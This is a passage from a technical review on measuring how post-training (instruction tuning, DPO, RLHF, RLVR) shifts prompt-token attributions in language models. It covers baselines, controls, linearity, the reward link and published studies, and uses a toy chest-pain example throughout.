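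The overlap between two models' top-ten word lists means little unless it is compared with chance. Two random lists of ten words share five on average if the prompt has 20 words, but only 0.1 if it has 1,000. One of Hemmat and Fatemi's datasets has only 13 features, so two top-ten lists always share at least seven, which gives an overlap of at least 0.54 (7/13). For several updates on that dataset, they report that ten features accounted for all of the attribution shift, but the top ten of 13 must account for at least 77% of any shift.

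Proietti and colleagues compare word scores for two tasks on the same models, using a random baseline. For each task, they select the smallest set of words that accounts for a given percentage of the total attribution, from 1% to 98%. They then compare the overlap between the two sets with the overlap in 100 random pairs of sets of the same sizes. They also calculate the attribution's average distance from the end of the text, which would show whether training had moved a model's reliance towards more recent words.

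Grouping tokens into prompt segments often gives the most readable summary. Tan and colleagues divide each input into the instruction, the query and the answer written so far, and compare the relevance of each. As with response totals, longer segments tend to have larger totals, and positive and negative scores can cancel. Averaging per token corrects for length but can understate the relevance of an instruction that depends on a single word, such as "not". Segments work best when the analyst has a specific prediction, for example that instruction tuning will increase the influence of the instruction.

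### Controls

Even a well-chosen measure will show some difference between any two models. Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for aligned measurements, such as running both models on the same prompts, and for evidence that a finding holds under changes that shouldn't affect it.

Scoring both models on the same prompts makes a comparison much more precise, because attributions usually vary more between prompts than between models. If the two models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, an unpaired comparison needs ten times as many prompts for the same precision.

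An analyst can paraphrase a prompt to test whether the shift in attribution depends on a phrase's meaning or on its exact wording and position. For example, "I have mild chest pain" could become "My chest hurts a little". Five paraphrases of one prompt aren't five independent observations, so the analyst should average their attributions before calculating any statistics. But *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* notes that averaging over samples detects a difference only if the two models consistently behave differently.

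Measuring how much the result depends on the training run requires repeating the same training with different random seeds, which testing more prompts can't replace. Ciaperoni and colleagues used three such runs. If the shift in a word's attribution varies between −1 and +1 across seeds, a precise estimate of +0.8 from one run describes only that run. Most published models come from a single run, so comparing their checkpoints supports conclusions about those models but not about DPO or reinforcement learning in general.

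A placebo model shows what training does regardless of the behaviour under study. Researchers train it in the same way as the updated model, but on data that shouldn't cause that behaviour; in the medical experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues used correct advice. Subtracting the placebo's shift from the updated model's shift gives

(updated − reference) − (placebo − reference) = updated − placebo

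The reference model's score cancels, but it is still needed to measure how far the placebo's score moved from it. A large shift in the placebo's score means that the training format or subject matter changes the attributions even without the harmful content.

Seeds and placebos work best together, but having few models limits the conclusions. With three updated models and three placebos, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are labeled as updated. Even if all three updated models score higher than every placebo, a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

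Confidence intervals show how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. A paired bootstrap draws a new set of prompts at random, with repetition, keeps both models' scores for each prompt together, and recalculates the average shift. This is repeated 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this for the rate at which their models recommended urgent care, and the same procedure works for attributions. For yes-or-no outcomes, they also used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models disagree.

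Testing every word separately will produce false discoveries. In a 500-word prompt where nothing has changed, about 25 words will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the words or segments of interest in advance, or by using a stricter threshold.

### A protocol for comparing two models

1. Name the reference model, the updated model and the words or segments whose influence training should change.
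2. Run both models on the same prompts and save a response from each. Check the full token sequences, including template markers and default system prompts.
3. Score both responses under both models, with the same attribution method, settings and baseline.
4. Use a logit difference or log-odds for short answers and a log-probability for long ones. Record how likely each response is under each model.
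5. Keep the raw, signed scores. If confidence has changed, also divide each model's scores by their root mean square.
6. Choose one summary measure that fits the prediction, and calculate the value it would have by chance.
7. Repeat the comparison with paraphrases, other training seeds and a placebo model.
8. Calculate paired confidence intervals over prompts, and report the result for every training run separately.

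## What does the difference between two attributions explain?

The analyst scores every word for both models under the same conditions, then subtracts the reference model's scores from the updated model's. For some attribution methods, the difference is itself an attribution of how much more or less likely training made the response.

### Subtraction and linearity

Write f_ref and f_upd for the two models' target scores. Integrated gradients are linear, so if the embeddings are the same in both models,

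IG_i(f_upd) − IG_i(f_ref) = IG_i(f_upd − f_ref)

Now let the target score be the log-probability of a fixed response y to the prompt x. The function on the right becomes

f_upd − f_ref = log( p_upd(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) )

This is the *log-ratio* of the two models. It is 0 if training left the response's probability unchanged and positive if training raised it. A word's attribution shift is therefore its contribution to the log-ratio. By completeness, the shifts add up to the log-ratio on the prompt minus the log-ratio on the baseline. This total is worth checking even if each model's scores passed their own check, because an error that is small compared with either target score can be large compared with the difference between them.

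Ciaperoni and colleagues object that comparing two explanations is not enough to explain a change. Linearity partly answers this objection, because here subtracting one attribution from the other explains the change in the model's output, though not what happened inside the model.

Shapley values have the same property. So do leave-one-out and gradient times input, although they lack completeness. The gradient norm is not linear. If a gradient goes from 3 to −3, its norm is 3 in both models, so the shift is 0, but the gradient of the log-ratio is −6, with a norm of 6. ContextCite's LASSO penalty also breaks linearity, as does dividing each model's scores by their overall size.

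The definition of linearity in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) requires both models to receive the same input and reference input. For ablation, this means filling each gap with the same text for both models. If each model fills the gaps with its own predictions, they receive different prompts and the equality fails.

Full fine-tuning can also change the embeddings. The shifts from integrated gradients still add up to the right total, because completeness holds for each model separately. But the point halfway between the baseline and "mild" is a different vector in each model, so part of the shift for "mild" may come from the change in its embedding. Deleting or replacing words avoids this problem because it edits the text directly.

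### The shifts in the medical example

The reference model computes 3c − 0.5m and the updated model computes 2c − 2mc. Their difference is

−c + 0.5m − 2mc

For "mild chest pain", this equals −2.5, the drop from 2.5 to 0. The table splits each word's shift by term.

| Term | What changed | Integrated gradients: "chest pain" | Integrated gradients: "mild" | Leave-one-out: "chest pain" | Leave-one-out: "mild" |
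|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −c | "Chest pain" adds one point less | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| +0.5m | "Mild" alone no longer subtracts half a point | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −2mc | The two together now subtract two points | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | −2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

The integrated-gradients shifts add up to −2.5, which is the actual change. The leave-one-out shifts add up to −4.5 because the method counts the whole interaction for each word. Each leave-one-out shift is still correct for deleting that word alone. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one score per feature can't match the effects of removing features both one at a time and in pairs unless the model is linear.

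The shift of −0.5 for "mild" combines two opposite changes, +0.5 and −1. If the user mentions only a mild symptom and no chest pain, the shift is +0.5. The average shift over many prompts could therefore be close to 0, which would suggest that training had hardly changed the word's effect.

"Chest pain" has the larger shift, even though the most striking new behaviour is the model's response to "mild", because the message is being compared with an empty prompt. With "chest pain" alone as the baseline, "mild" gets the entire shift of −1.5. That baseline is better for explaining why the update treats mild chest pain so differently from chest pain in general.

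Shifts also leave out any change that the baseline shares. Suppose the updated model added one point in favour of urgent care to the score of every prompt, including the empty one. The score for "mild chest pain" would fall by only 1.5, but the shifts would still be −2 and −0.5. Reporting the change on the baseline alongside the shifts accounts for the one-point difference.

### Why relevance propagation is different

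The scores from layer-wise relevance propagation depend on how a network computes a function, so the log-ratio doesn't have a single relevance attribution. If an analyst runs both models side by side in one network that subtracts their outputs, the relevance rules return exactly the difference between the two sets of scores. Another network could compute the same log-ratio but produce different scores.

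*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that multiply the inputs 2, 3 and 4, one as (2 × 3) × 4 and the other as 2 × (3 × 4). AttnLRP splits relevance equally at each multiplication, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12 in the first network and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. If training turned the first network into the second, the shifts would be +6, 0 and −6, although both networks compute the same function. These shifts add up to 0, so their total wouldn't reveal the problem. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both networks, so its shifts are all 0.

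Post-training keeps the model's architecture, so it can't reorder the multiplications, but it can change the weights. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more freedom than it needs may compute the same function with two different sets of weights. A relevance shift can contain both *semantic* change, in what a model computes, and *syntactic* change, in how the model represents it, a distinction made in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022).

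### The link to reward

In RLHF, the log-ratio has a further meaning. Suppose the frozen copy in the KL penalty is also the reference model in the comparison, and β is the penalty's strength. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) credits to Korbak and colleagues (2022), that the best possible model under the RLHF objective is

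p_upd(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by p_ref and taking logarithms gives

log( p_upd(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to derive DPO, not to study attribution. But the left-hand side is the log-ratio, so combining the identity with linearity gives

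shift for word i = (word i's contribution to the reward)/β − (word i's contribution to log Z)

The second term depends only on the prompt, and it can dominate. Treat calling an ambulance and resting at home as the only two possible responses. The reference model gives calling a probability of 92.4% for "mild chest pain". Suppose the reward is 0 for calling and 2.5β for resting. Then

Z = 0.924 × exp(0) + 0.076 × exp(2.5) ≈ 1.85

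and log Z is about 0.61. The log-ratio for calling is 0 − 0.61 = −0.61, which takes its probability from 92.4% to 50%. Calling became less likely only because resting earned more. Attributing the log-probability of "Call an ambulance" alone would explain log Z and nothing about that response's own reward.

A contrastive target removes log Z, because it is the same for both responses:

change in log-odds of a over b = ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) / β

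The log-ratio for resting is 2.5 − 0.61 = 1.89. Subtracting this from −0.61 gives the −2.5 from before. If β is 0.1, integrated-gradients shifts of −2 and −0.5 mean that "chest pain" contributed −0.2 and "mild" −0.05 to the reward advantage of calling over resting. Training with the same reward and half the β would double both shifts. To compare runs with different values of β, the analyst should first multiply each run's shifts by its β.

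Some features of a reward can't affect the shifts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same best model if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. If a reward model scored every response one point higher whenever the user wrote "please", training to the optimum would produce the same model as without that bonus.

### When the link breaks

Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the *implicit reward*. An analyst can calculate it for any two models, given a value for β, so a shift always explains an implicit reward. The shift explains the reward that developers used only if the identity holds at least approximately.

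Training may stop well short of the optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the derivation also assumes that the model can represent any function and that the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, so learning the right answer to one prompt can change its answer to another.

The training objective averages over a set of real prompts, so it does not require the identity to hold on the artificial inputs that some attribution methods use. Leave-one-out uses the model's output on inputs such as "I have mild.", and integrated gradients uses its gradients on inputs such as an embedding halfway between a word and zero. Replacing a phrase with a plausible alternative keeps the comparison closer to the prompts that the objective covers.

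Without a KL penalty, which many RLVR recipes omit, the identity no longer follows. Suppose two correct solutions to a maths problem earn the same reward. A model that always writes the first does as well under this objective as a model that always writes the second, but their log-ratios are very different, so the reward can't determine the shifts.

The identity also applies to complete responses. The log-ratio of a response's first word needn't equal any reward for that word. And if the comparison runs from a pretrained model to a finished assistant, the total shift is

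(assistant − SFT model) + (SFT model − pretrained model)

Only the first part can have this interpretation, since supervised fine-tuning doesn't maximise a reward under a KL penalty.

If the reward model is available, an analyst can test the link before relying on it. The change in log-odds between two responses should match their reward difference divided by β. The analyst can check this first on new prompts, then on the altered prompts that the attribution uses.

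### Earlier work on explaining model change

Researchers studied this problem in smaller models before applying attribution shifts to language models. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) took examples that both an old and a new model classified correctly, explained each model's prediction, and measured the Euclidean distance or the angle between the two explanations.

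Muschalik and colleagues, who credit Hammer and Hüllermeier with the initial idea of explaining changes directly, worked on models that keep learning from a stream of data. They argue that users who already understand a model need an explanation only of what has changed. Their method tracks *permutation importance*, the rise in a model's error when the values of one feature are shuffled among examples. This describes the feature's role across a dataset, not in a single prediction. They also discuss the *expected discrepancy*, the average distance between two models' outputs. In the medical example, the score changes by 0, 0.5, −1 and −2.5 on the four prompts, so the expected discrepancy is 1 if all four are equally common.

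DeltaXplainer, from *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), uses rules to describe where two models' predictions differ. A rule can include a combination directly, such as "the prompt contains both 'chest pain' and 'mild'", whereas an attribution has to divide the combination's effect between the two expressions.

### Delta-Audit

Hemmat and Fatemi propose a set of measures for judging attribution shifts. They calculate scores by replacing one feature at a time with its average in the training data, or by averaging the results for the mean and the median. Besides the size and concentration of the shifts, their measures include:

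- *conservation error*, the average gap between the sum of the shifts and the change in the model's output
- *coupling*, the correlation across examples between the total size of the shifts and the size of the change in output
- how much the shifts move when the analyst adds noise, changes the baseline or replaces several features together

The experiments used five kinds of classical model and three small datasets, covering breast cancer, wines and handwritten digits. Three changes to each kind of model, such as limiting the depth of the trees in a random forest, gave 45 comparisons.

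| Model | Average size of shift | Conservation error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.2 | 29.6 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.4 | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Hemmat and Fatemi conclude that structural changes produce large shifts that follow changes in the output, while cosmetic changes produce almost none. In five comparisons that they treat as cosmetic or small, the conservation error was exactly 0 and the ten highest-scoring features were the same before and after. These comparisons are useful controls because a method that found shifts in them would be unreliable.

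The differences between kinds of model are harder to interpret. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models have no decision function in the scikit-learn software used, so their target score is the log-odds of a class. If all five neighbours agree, the probability is 1 and the log-odds would be infinite, so Hemmat and Fatemi add 10⁻⁹, which makes the score about 20.7. If one neighbour disagrees, the score is only 1.4. A single changed vote can move the score by about 19 points, which probably explains much of why these two kinds of model have the largest shifts.

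Their conservation error also leaves out any difference between the two models at the baseline, so even a method with perfect completeness would have an error if training had changed the output there. For example, logistic regression has a linear decision function, so replacing features one at a time gives scores that add up exactly, and its error of 0.5 must come from the baseline. For random forests, interactions between features probably contribute too. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend switching to a method such as integrated gradients when the error is high, but the error would reach 0 only if they also subtracted the change at the baseline.

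High coupling is weaker evidence than it seems. Each feature's shift equals the change in output on the original example minus the change after replacing that feature, so every shift already includes the change in output it is used to predict. One of the highest values, 0.96, came from a support vector machine on the wine data with two settings of the gamma parameter. Hemmat and Fatemi list this result among large structural changes but elsewhere call the same change in gamma cosmetic. On standardised data like theirs, the two settings are the same apart from rounding. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can be nearly perfect even when both the shifts and the changes in output are negligible.

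The preprint also contains leftover citation markers from a chatbot, which is a reason to rerun the published code before relying on the reported numbers. The preprint's proposed thresholds for flagging a risky update, such as a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.15, come from models with 13 to 64 input features. Hemmat and Fatemi leave text and large language models to future work.

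## What changes when a pretrained model is instruction-tuned?

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared prompt attributions in LLaMA, a pretrained model, with those in Vicuna, the same model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They concluded that instruction tuning helps a model recognise the instruction in a prompt and keep using it throughout the response. They also examined Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, but only their weights, so the main attribution result rests on one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Vicuna.

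### Importance density

Wu and colleagues first score the prompt tokens with gradient times input, using the probability of each response token as the target. For each response token, they divide the prompt tokens' scores by the highest one, multiply by 10 and round up. They then set results of 7 or less to zero, which leaves only the prompt tokens that score more than 70% as high as the top one.

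A prompt token now has one score for each of the M response tokens, s₁ to s_M. Its *importance density* is the l1 norm of these scores divided by their lp norm, with p = 4:

density = (s₁ + ... + s_M) / (s₁⁴ + ... + s_M⁴)^(1/4)

Suppose a prompt asks for "mild chest pain" in French, and the model replies "douleur thoracique légère". The table shows invented scores before and after this processing.

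| Prompt token | "douleur" | "thoracique" | "légère" | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | 0.09 → 9 | 0.32 → 8 | 0.15 → 8 | 2.27 |
| "mild" | 0.01 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 10 | 1.00 |
| "chest" | 0.02 → 0 | 0.40 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 1.00 |
| "pain" | 0.10 → 10 | 0.08 → 0 | 0.02 → 0 | 1.00 |

"French" never has the highest score, but it comes close for every word of the reply, so it has by far the highest density.

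The density is higher when a token's influence is spread over the response. Scores of (1, 1) give 2/2^(1/4) = 1.68, while (2, 0) gives 2/2 = 1.00. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, that if two tokens have the same total importance, the one with the greater maximum has the higher density. The paper cites *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) for a proof. But *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* lists the l2 norm divided by the l1 norm as a measure that rises with concentration, so the inverted ratio must fall as concentration rises. The sentence is probably a mistake, since the rest of the paper uses high density to mean steady influence.

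Dividing by the top score cancels the factor that shrinks probability gradients when a model is confident, so Vicuna can't score lower just because it is more confident. But like other ways of normalising scores, it hides changes in overall influence. The density can show that instruction words rank among the prompt's highest-scoring words more often after tuning, but not that the prompt as a whole gained influence.

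### Results for LLaMA and Vicuna

The prompts came from the test sets of Self-Instruct (252 prompts), LIMA (300) and MT-Bench (80). Wu and colleagues marked the instruction sentences by hand and labelled each response "followed" or "unfollowed". They also normalised the densities to make different prompts comparable, but they give no formula for this step. These are the average densities on instruction words:

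| Dataset | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, unfollowed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

On every dataset, density is higher for followed responses than for those not followed, and higher for Vicuna than for LLaMA. All six p-values are below 0.05, although only two of the three differences between the models are described in the text as significant. The weakest result is on MT-Bench, with a p-value of 0.038.

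The distributions behind these averages overlap a lot, because the standard deviations are around 0.5. If the densities are roughly normally distributed, a random followed response has a higher density than a random unfollowed one about 68% of the time on Self-Instruct, 70% on LIMA and 76% on MT-Bench, compared with 50% by chance. A random Vicuna response has a higher density than a random LLaMA response 58% to 67% of the time. So density is associated with instruction following, but it's a rather poor predictor for any single response.

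The labels make even this harder to interpret. "Followed" includes responses that contain some useful information but organise it badly, while "unfollowed" covers only responses that are random or repetitive. A simple check for repetition might therefore separate the two groups as well as the density does, but the paper doesn't test this.

Two cases in the appendix show how the density can go wrong:

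- Asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, Vicuna repeated the question's wording four times with contradictory endings. The whole prompt was an instruction, and its words influenced the response from start to finish, so the density was high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this as a failure of their measure.
- Asked to rewrite a wordy sentence more clearly, Vicuna did so quite well. The only instruction words with lasting influence were "The sentence you", and "Rewrite" wasn't among them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was only pretending to follow the instruction.

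The second conclusion is hard to accept without another test. Gradient times input may have missed the influence of "Rewrite", which would have been easy to check by deleting the word and running the model again. If a good response with a low density is treated as pretence, no good response could be evidence against the measure.

### Different models, different responses

Vicuna and LLaMA each wrote their own responses, so the gap between them combines the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the text. Scoring both responses under both models would separate the two effects.

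The generated text could greatly affect this result. In the paper's main example, the prompt asks for an analysis of an email's tone. Both models begin by repeating the email, but only Vicuna goes on to analyse it. While a model copies an email, the most influential prompt token is usually the word it is copying, and the instruction words fall below the 70% threshold. LLaMA's density on instruction words could therefore be low because of what it wrote, and Vicuna might score just as low on the same text.

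By a rough calculation from the published averages, a lower rate of following prompts could explain the whole gap between LLaMA and Vicuna on Self-Instruct, without any change in how a model produces a given kind of response. Vicuna's average of 1.13 is what its separate averages for followed and unfollowed prompts would produce if it followed about 71% of them. If it followed only 14%, the same two averages would produce 0.94, which is LLaMA's average. A lower rate can't quite explain the gap on LIMA, where LLaMA's average is about 0.01 below even Vicuna's average for unfollowed prompts. Wu and colleagues don't report how often LLaMA followed its prompts, so its actual rate can't be checked against the 14% figure.

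They checked whether position could explain their result, since instructions often come at the beginning or end of a prompt. They cut each sentence into four equal parts and calculated each part's share of the sentence's density. In LLaMA, Vicuna and Alpaca (another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA), the first and last parts received more than the middle. This pattern was strongest in LLaMA, before tuning, so it doesn't easily explain why Vicuna's instruction words scored higher.

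However, this control only measures position within a sentence. Dividing by each sentence's total removes any difference between sentences, so the control can't show whether an instruction gains influence from being the first or last sentence of a prompt. Moving the instruction from one end of the prompt to the other would test that.

### Changes in attention

Wu and colleagues also looked for changes in the attention heads. For each head, they listed the pairs of words that its query and key weights link most strongly. For each verb, they calculated the share of heads in which the number of pairs had risen, counting only heads in which it had changed. A share of 50% means no overall trend. In the first eight layers, the average share for 45 instruction verbs, such as "write" and "classify", was 66% in the LLaMA family and 69% in the Mistral family. For common verbs, it was 50% and 53%. No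 other group of layers showed a significant difference in either family. This result doesn't depend on what the models wrote, but it also doesn't show that these heads affect the output.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, fed LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna the same text, so differences between the models' responses could not affect the comparison. They put an instruction, either "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:", in front of sentences from five English science articles and measured how much the attention among the words of each sentence changed. They call their measure Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, which has no upper limit.

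The divergence between two versions of Vicuna 13B that differ only in minor training details served as the threshold for a large change. Adding an instruction as a prefix changed attention by more than this threshold in LLaMA, Alpaca, and Vicuna, especially in the earlier layers. In the deeper layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. This growth didn't appear when the prefix was five random words. Without a prefix, tuning changed attention very little, and only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than the threshold.

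Gao and colleagues conclude that LLaMA was sensitive to instructions before tuning and that tuning increased this sensitivity in the deeper layers. Their comparison is better controlled than the density comparison because it uses shared text and a random prefix. But it measures attention weights averaged over heads, which aren't attributions, and leaves out attention to the instruction itself.

A newer pair of models shows a similar pattern. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The two versions had similar internal states at matching depths on web text, but differed in the later layers on prompts with instructions.

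### Instruction following without instructions

If pretrained models are already sensitive to instructions, fine-tuning might make them follow instructions even when the training data contains none. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) by fine-tuning models on 1,030 responses from LIMA, with an empty string in place of each instruction. This *response tuning* teaches a model what good responses look like but not which instruction each one answers.

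An automated judge then compared the resulting models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, where a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time and OLMo-7B won 43.7%, compared with 2.4% and 4.7% for the untuned models. OLMo-7B is more informative because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining. Rephrasing the instruction doesn't explain the result either, since fewer than 10% of the responses begin that way, and removing most of these restatements left OLMo's win rate almost the same.

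Hewitt and colleagues also measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to some other instruction. If the instruction had no effect on these probabilities, the model would do this half the time.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning didn't improve the model's ability to use the instruction to choose between two good responses. Before tuning, the instruction already affected which one was more likely, but other kinds of text, such as more questions, were more likely than either.

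In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used three handwritten rules to adjust Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities without changing its weights. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, change the probabilities of 15 specific tokens, and penalise repetition. The adjusted model won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model.

None of the rules refers to the instruction, so with the response so far held fixed, they change the log-odds of one next token over another by the same amount whatever the prompt is. If the target score is that log-odds, every prompt word's attribution shift is exactly zero under leave-one-out or integrated gradients. A model can therefore become much better at following instructions without the instruction gaining any influence over these log-odds. Real instruction tuning probably doesn't work this way, but better instruction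 following alone isn't evidence that tuning made models rely more on instruction words.

Training on instructions does help models meet detailed requirements. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated response tuning on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. People rated most of the responses acceptable, but on a test that breaks each prompt into separate requirements, response-tuned Llama satisfied 69% of them and the instruction-tuned version 77%. For Gemma the figures were 74% and 79%. In one example, the prompt asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each question, and the response-tuned model put the keywords first. An attribution study might therefore find more by scoring phrases like "after the question" than by scoring the instruction as a whole.

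### Which response tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied the response instead of the prompt in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 queries, then gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B each query and the response up to each position. The chat model's next token was the pretrained model's top prediction at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The two models' predictions grew more alike as the response went on.

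This *token distribution shift* analysis uses a fixed response that is always written by the chat model. The pretrained model therefore has a well-formed beginning to continue at each position, which may explain much of the agreement between the models. A few differences can also matter a lot. A blog post on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares this to chess, where a strong engine might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves and the difficulty lies in finding the other 5%.

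The two models can agree on a token while relying on different prompt words, so attribution may still shift at the positions Lin and colleagues found unchanged. Their result is a reason to report the changed positions separately, since an average over a 200-token response would include roughly 155 tokens on which the models agree.

### The effect of the chat template

Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning reduces the influence of the user's text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant document and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. Most made more errors after tuning when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, the tuned models made far fewer errors, and some did better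 than their pretrained versions.

Wang and colleagues then measured attention in a middle layer, using the head that attends most to the user's text. Adding the template reduced attention to that text in every model. Some models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, still retrieved the sentence perfectly at the document lengths in this test, so less attention doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer. When they artificially increased attention to the user's text in Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, still short of the 95.8% it reached without the template. The training data may also affect where a model attends. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) presents attention maps in which a model trained in the standard way attends more to its own earlier words than one trained with supporting context does.

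These findings are compatible with the density results, because instruction words could rank higher among the prompt tokens even as the prompt as a whole lost influence. The density would reflect only the change in ranking. The two studies may also have tested different conditions, since the prompts Wu and colleagues print contain plain markers such as "Input:" and "Output:" but no chat template.

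### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the density comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' findings about the models' weights as evidence of deep changes, but its own experiments concern how models process repeated information. Tan and colleagues' recent attributions for Olmo 3 checkpoints begin after supervised fine-tuning has started, so they don't include the pretrained model.

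The closest recent evidence is from *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which searched Llama 3 models for the attention heads that carry information about the task, ranking heads by how much they contribute to predicting the correct next token. Both the pretrained and the post-trained models had heads that carried this information from instructions. In the pretrained models, these heads were on average several layers deeper than the heads that carried it from worked examples. After post-training, the two groups were at almost the same depth.

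## What changes under preference tuning and reinforcement learning?

Researchers have published even less about the later stages of post-training than about instruction tuning. Only one paper, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, appears to compare prompt attributions for the same language model before and after DPO and RLVR. In it, Tan and colleagues try to explain why models fail benchmark questions, and their before-and-after comparison covers one 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. Other researchers have measured how reinforcement learning changes which tokens a model chooses or how it responds to information about grading, and their results suggest what an attribution study should look for.

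### Which failures could be explained

Tan and colleagues began with failures by Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, with each model always choosing its most likely next token.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Model | Failures collected | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as avoiding commas | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks in simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
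| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

The researchers could use a failure only if it had a clear first wrong token and a replacement that would correct the response. They looked for the replacement among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among those of a larger Qwen3 model, and chose one by hand if neither list had a suitable candidate. They still found no replacement for 67% of the IFEval failures and 68% of the GAIA2 failures. On EvalPlus, the problem was more often the first wrong token, which they couldn't identify in 43% of cases.

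The usable failures are therefore ones that a single token could fix. This probably excludes cases where the model misunderstood the whole task or made several small errors that added up.

The number of usable cases is also unclear, because 20.8% of 265 would be 55 IFEval failures, but an appendix gives a total of 21 for Qwen3-0.6B.

The exact choice of replacement seems to matter less. For each of 12 failures, the researchers tried three other pairs of tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

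### What the attributions showed

The target score is the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one, so prompt tokens with positive attribution scores favour the wrong token and those with negative scores favour the right one.

One IFEval prompt is a request for a Japanese travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. After writing "In the land of thy golden halls", Qwen3-0.6B ranks a comma above the word "and" as the next token. AttnLRP, the relevance method used throughout the study, gives the word "commas" in the instruction a clearly negative score in Qwen3-4B but no negative score in Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's error *underweighting* a relevant token. This was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, though some models also gave too much weight to irrelevant tokens.

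On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the token scores alone explained most of the usable failures. Failures on MATH were harder to explain. In one problem, Qwen3-0.6B continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with the digit 0 instead of 1. The true value is about 1.415, and no word in the prompt explains the error.

For such cases, the researchers built *attribution graphs*, which follow relevance from token to token through the layers. Many MATH failures remained unexplained even with these graphs. The researchers suggest that explaining arithmetic errors may require tracing individual neurons, since the graphs combine all the numbers in a hidden state into one score. In another MATH failure, the graph traced the wrong choice mostly to the beginning-of-text marker and hardly at all to the reasoning.

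The token scores explained 34 of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and the researchers used graphs to examine the other 23. They tried to sort these graphs into types, but grouping them by how relevance grew through the layers gave different results from grouping them by where the relevance came from.

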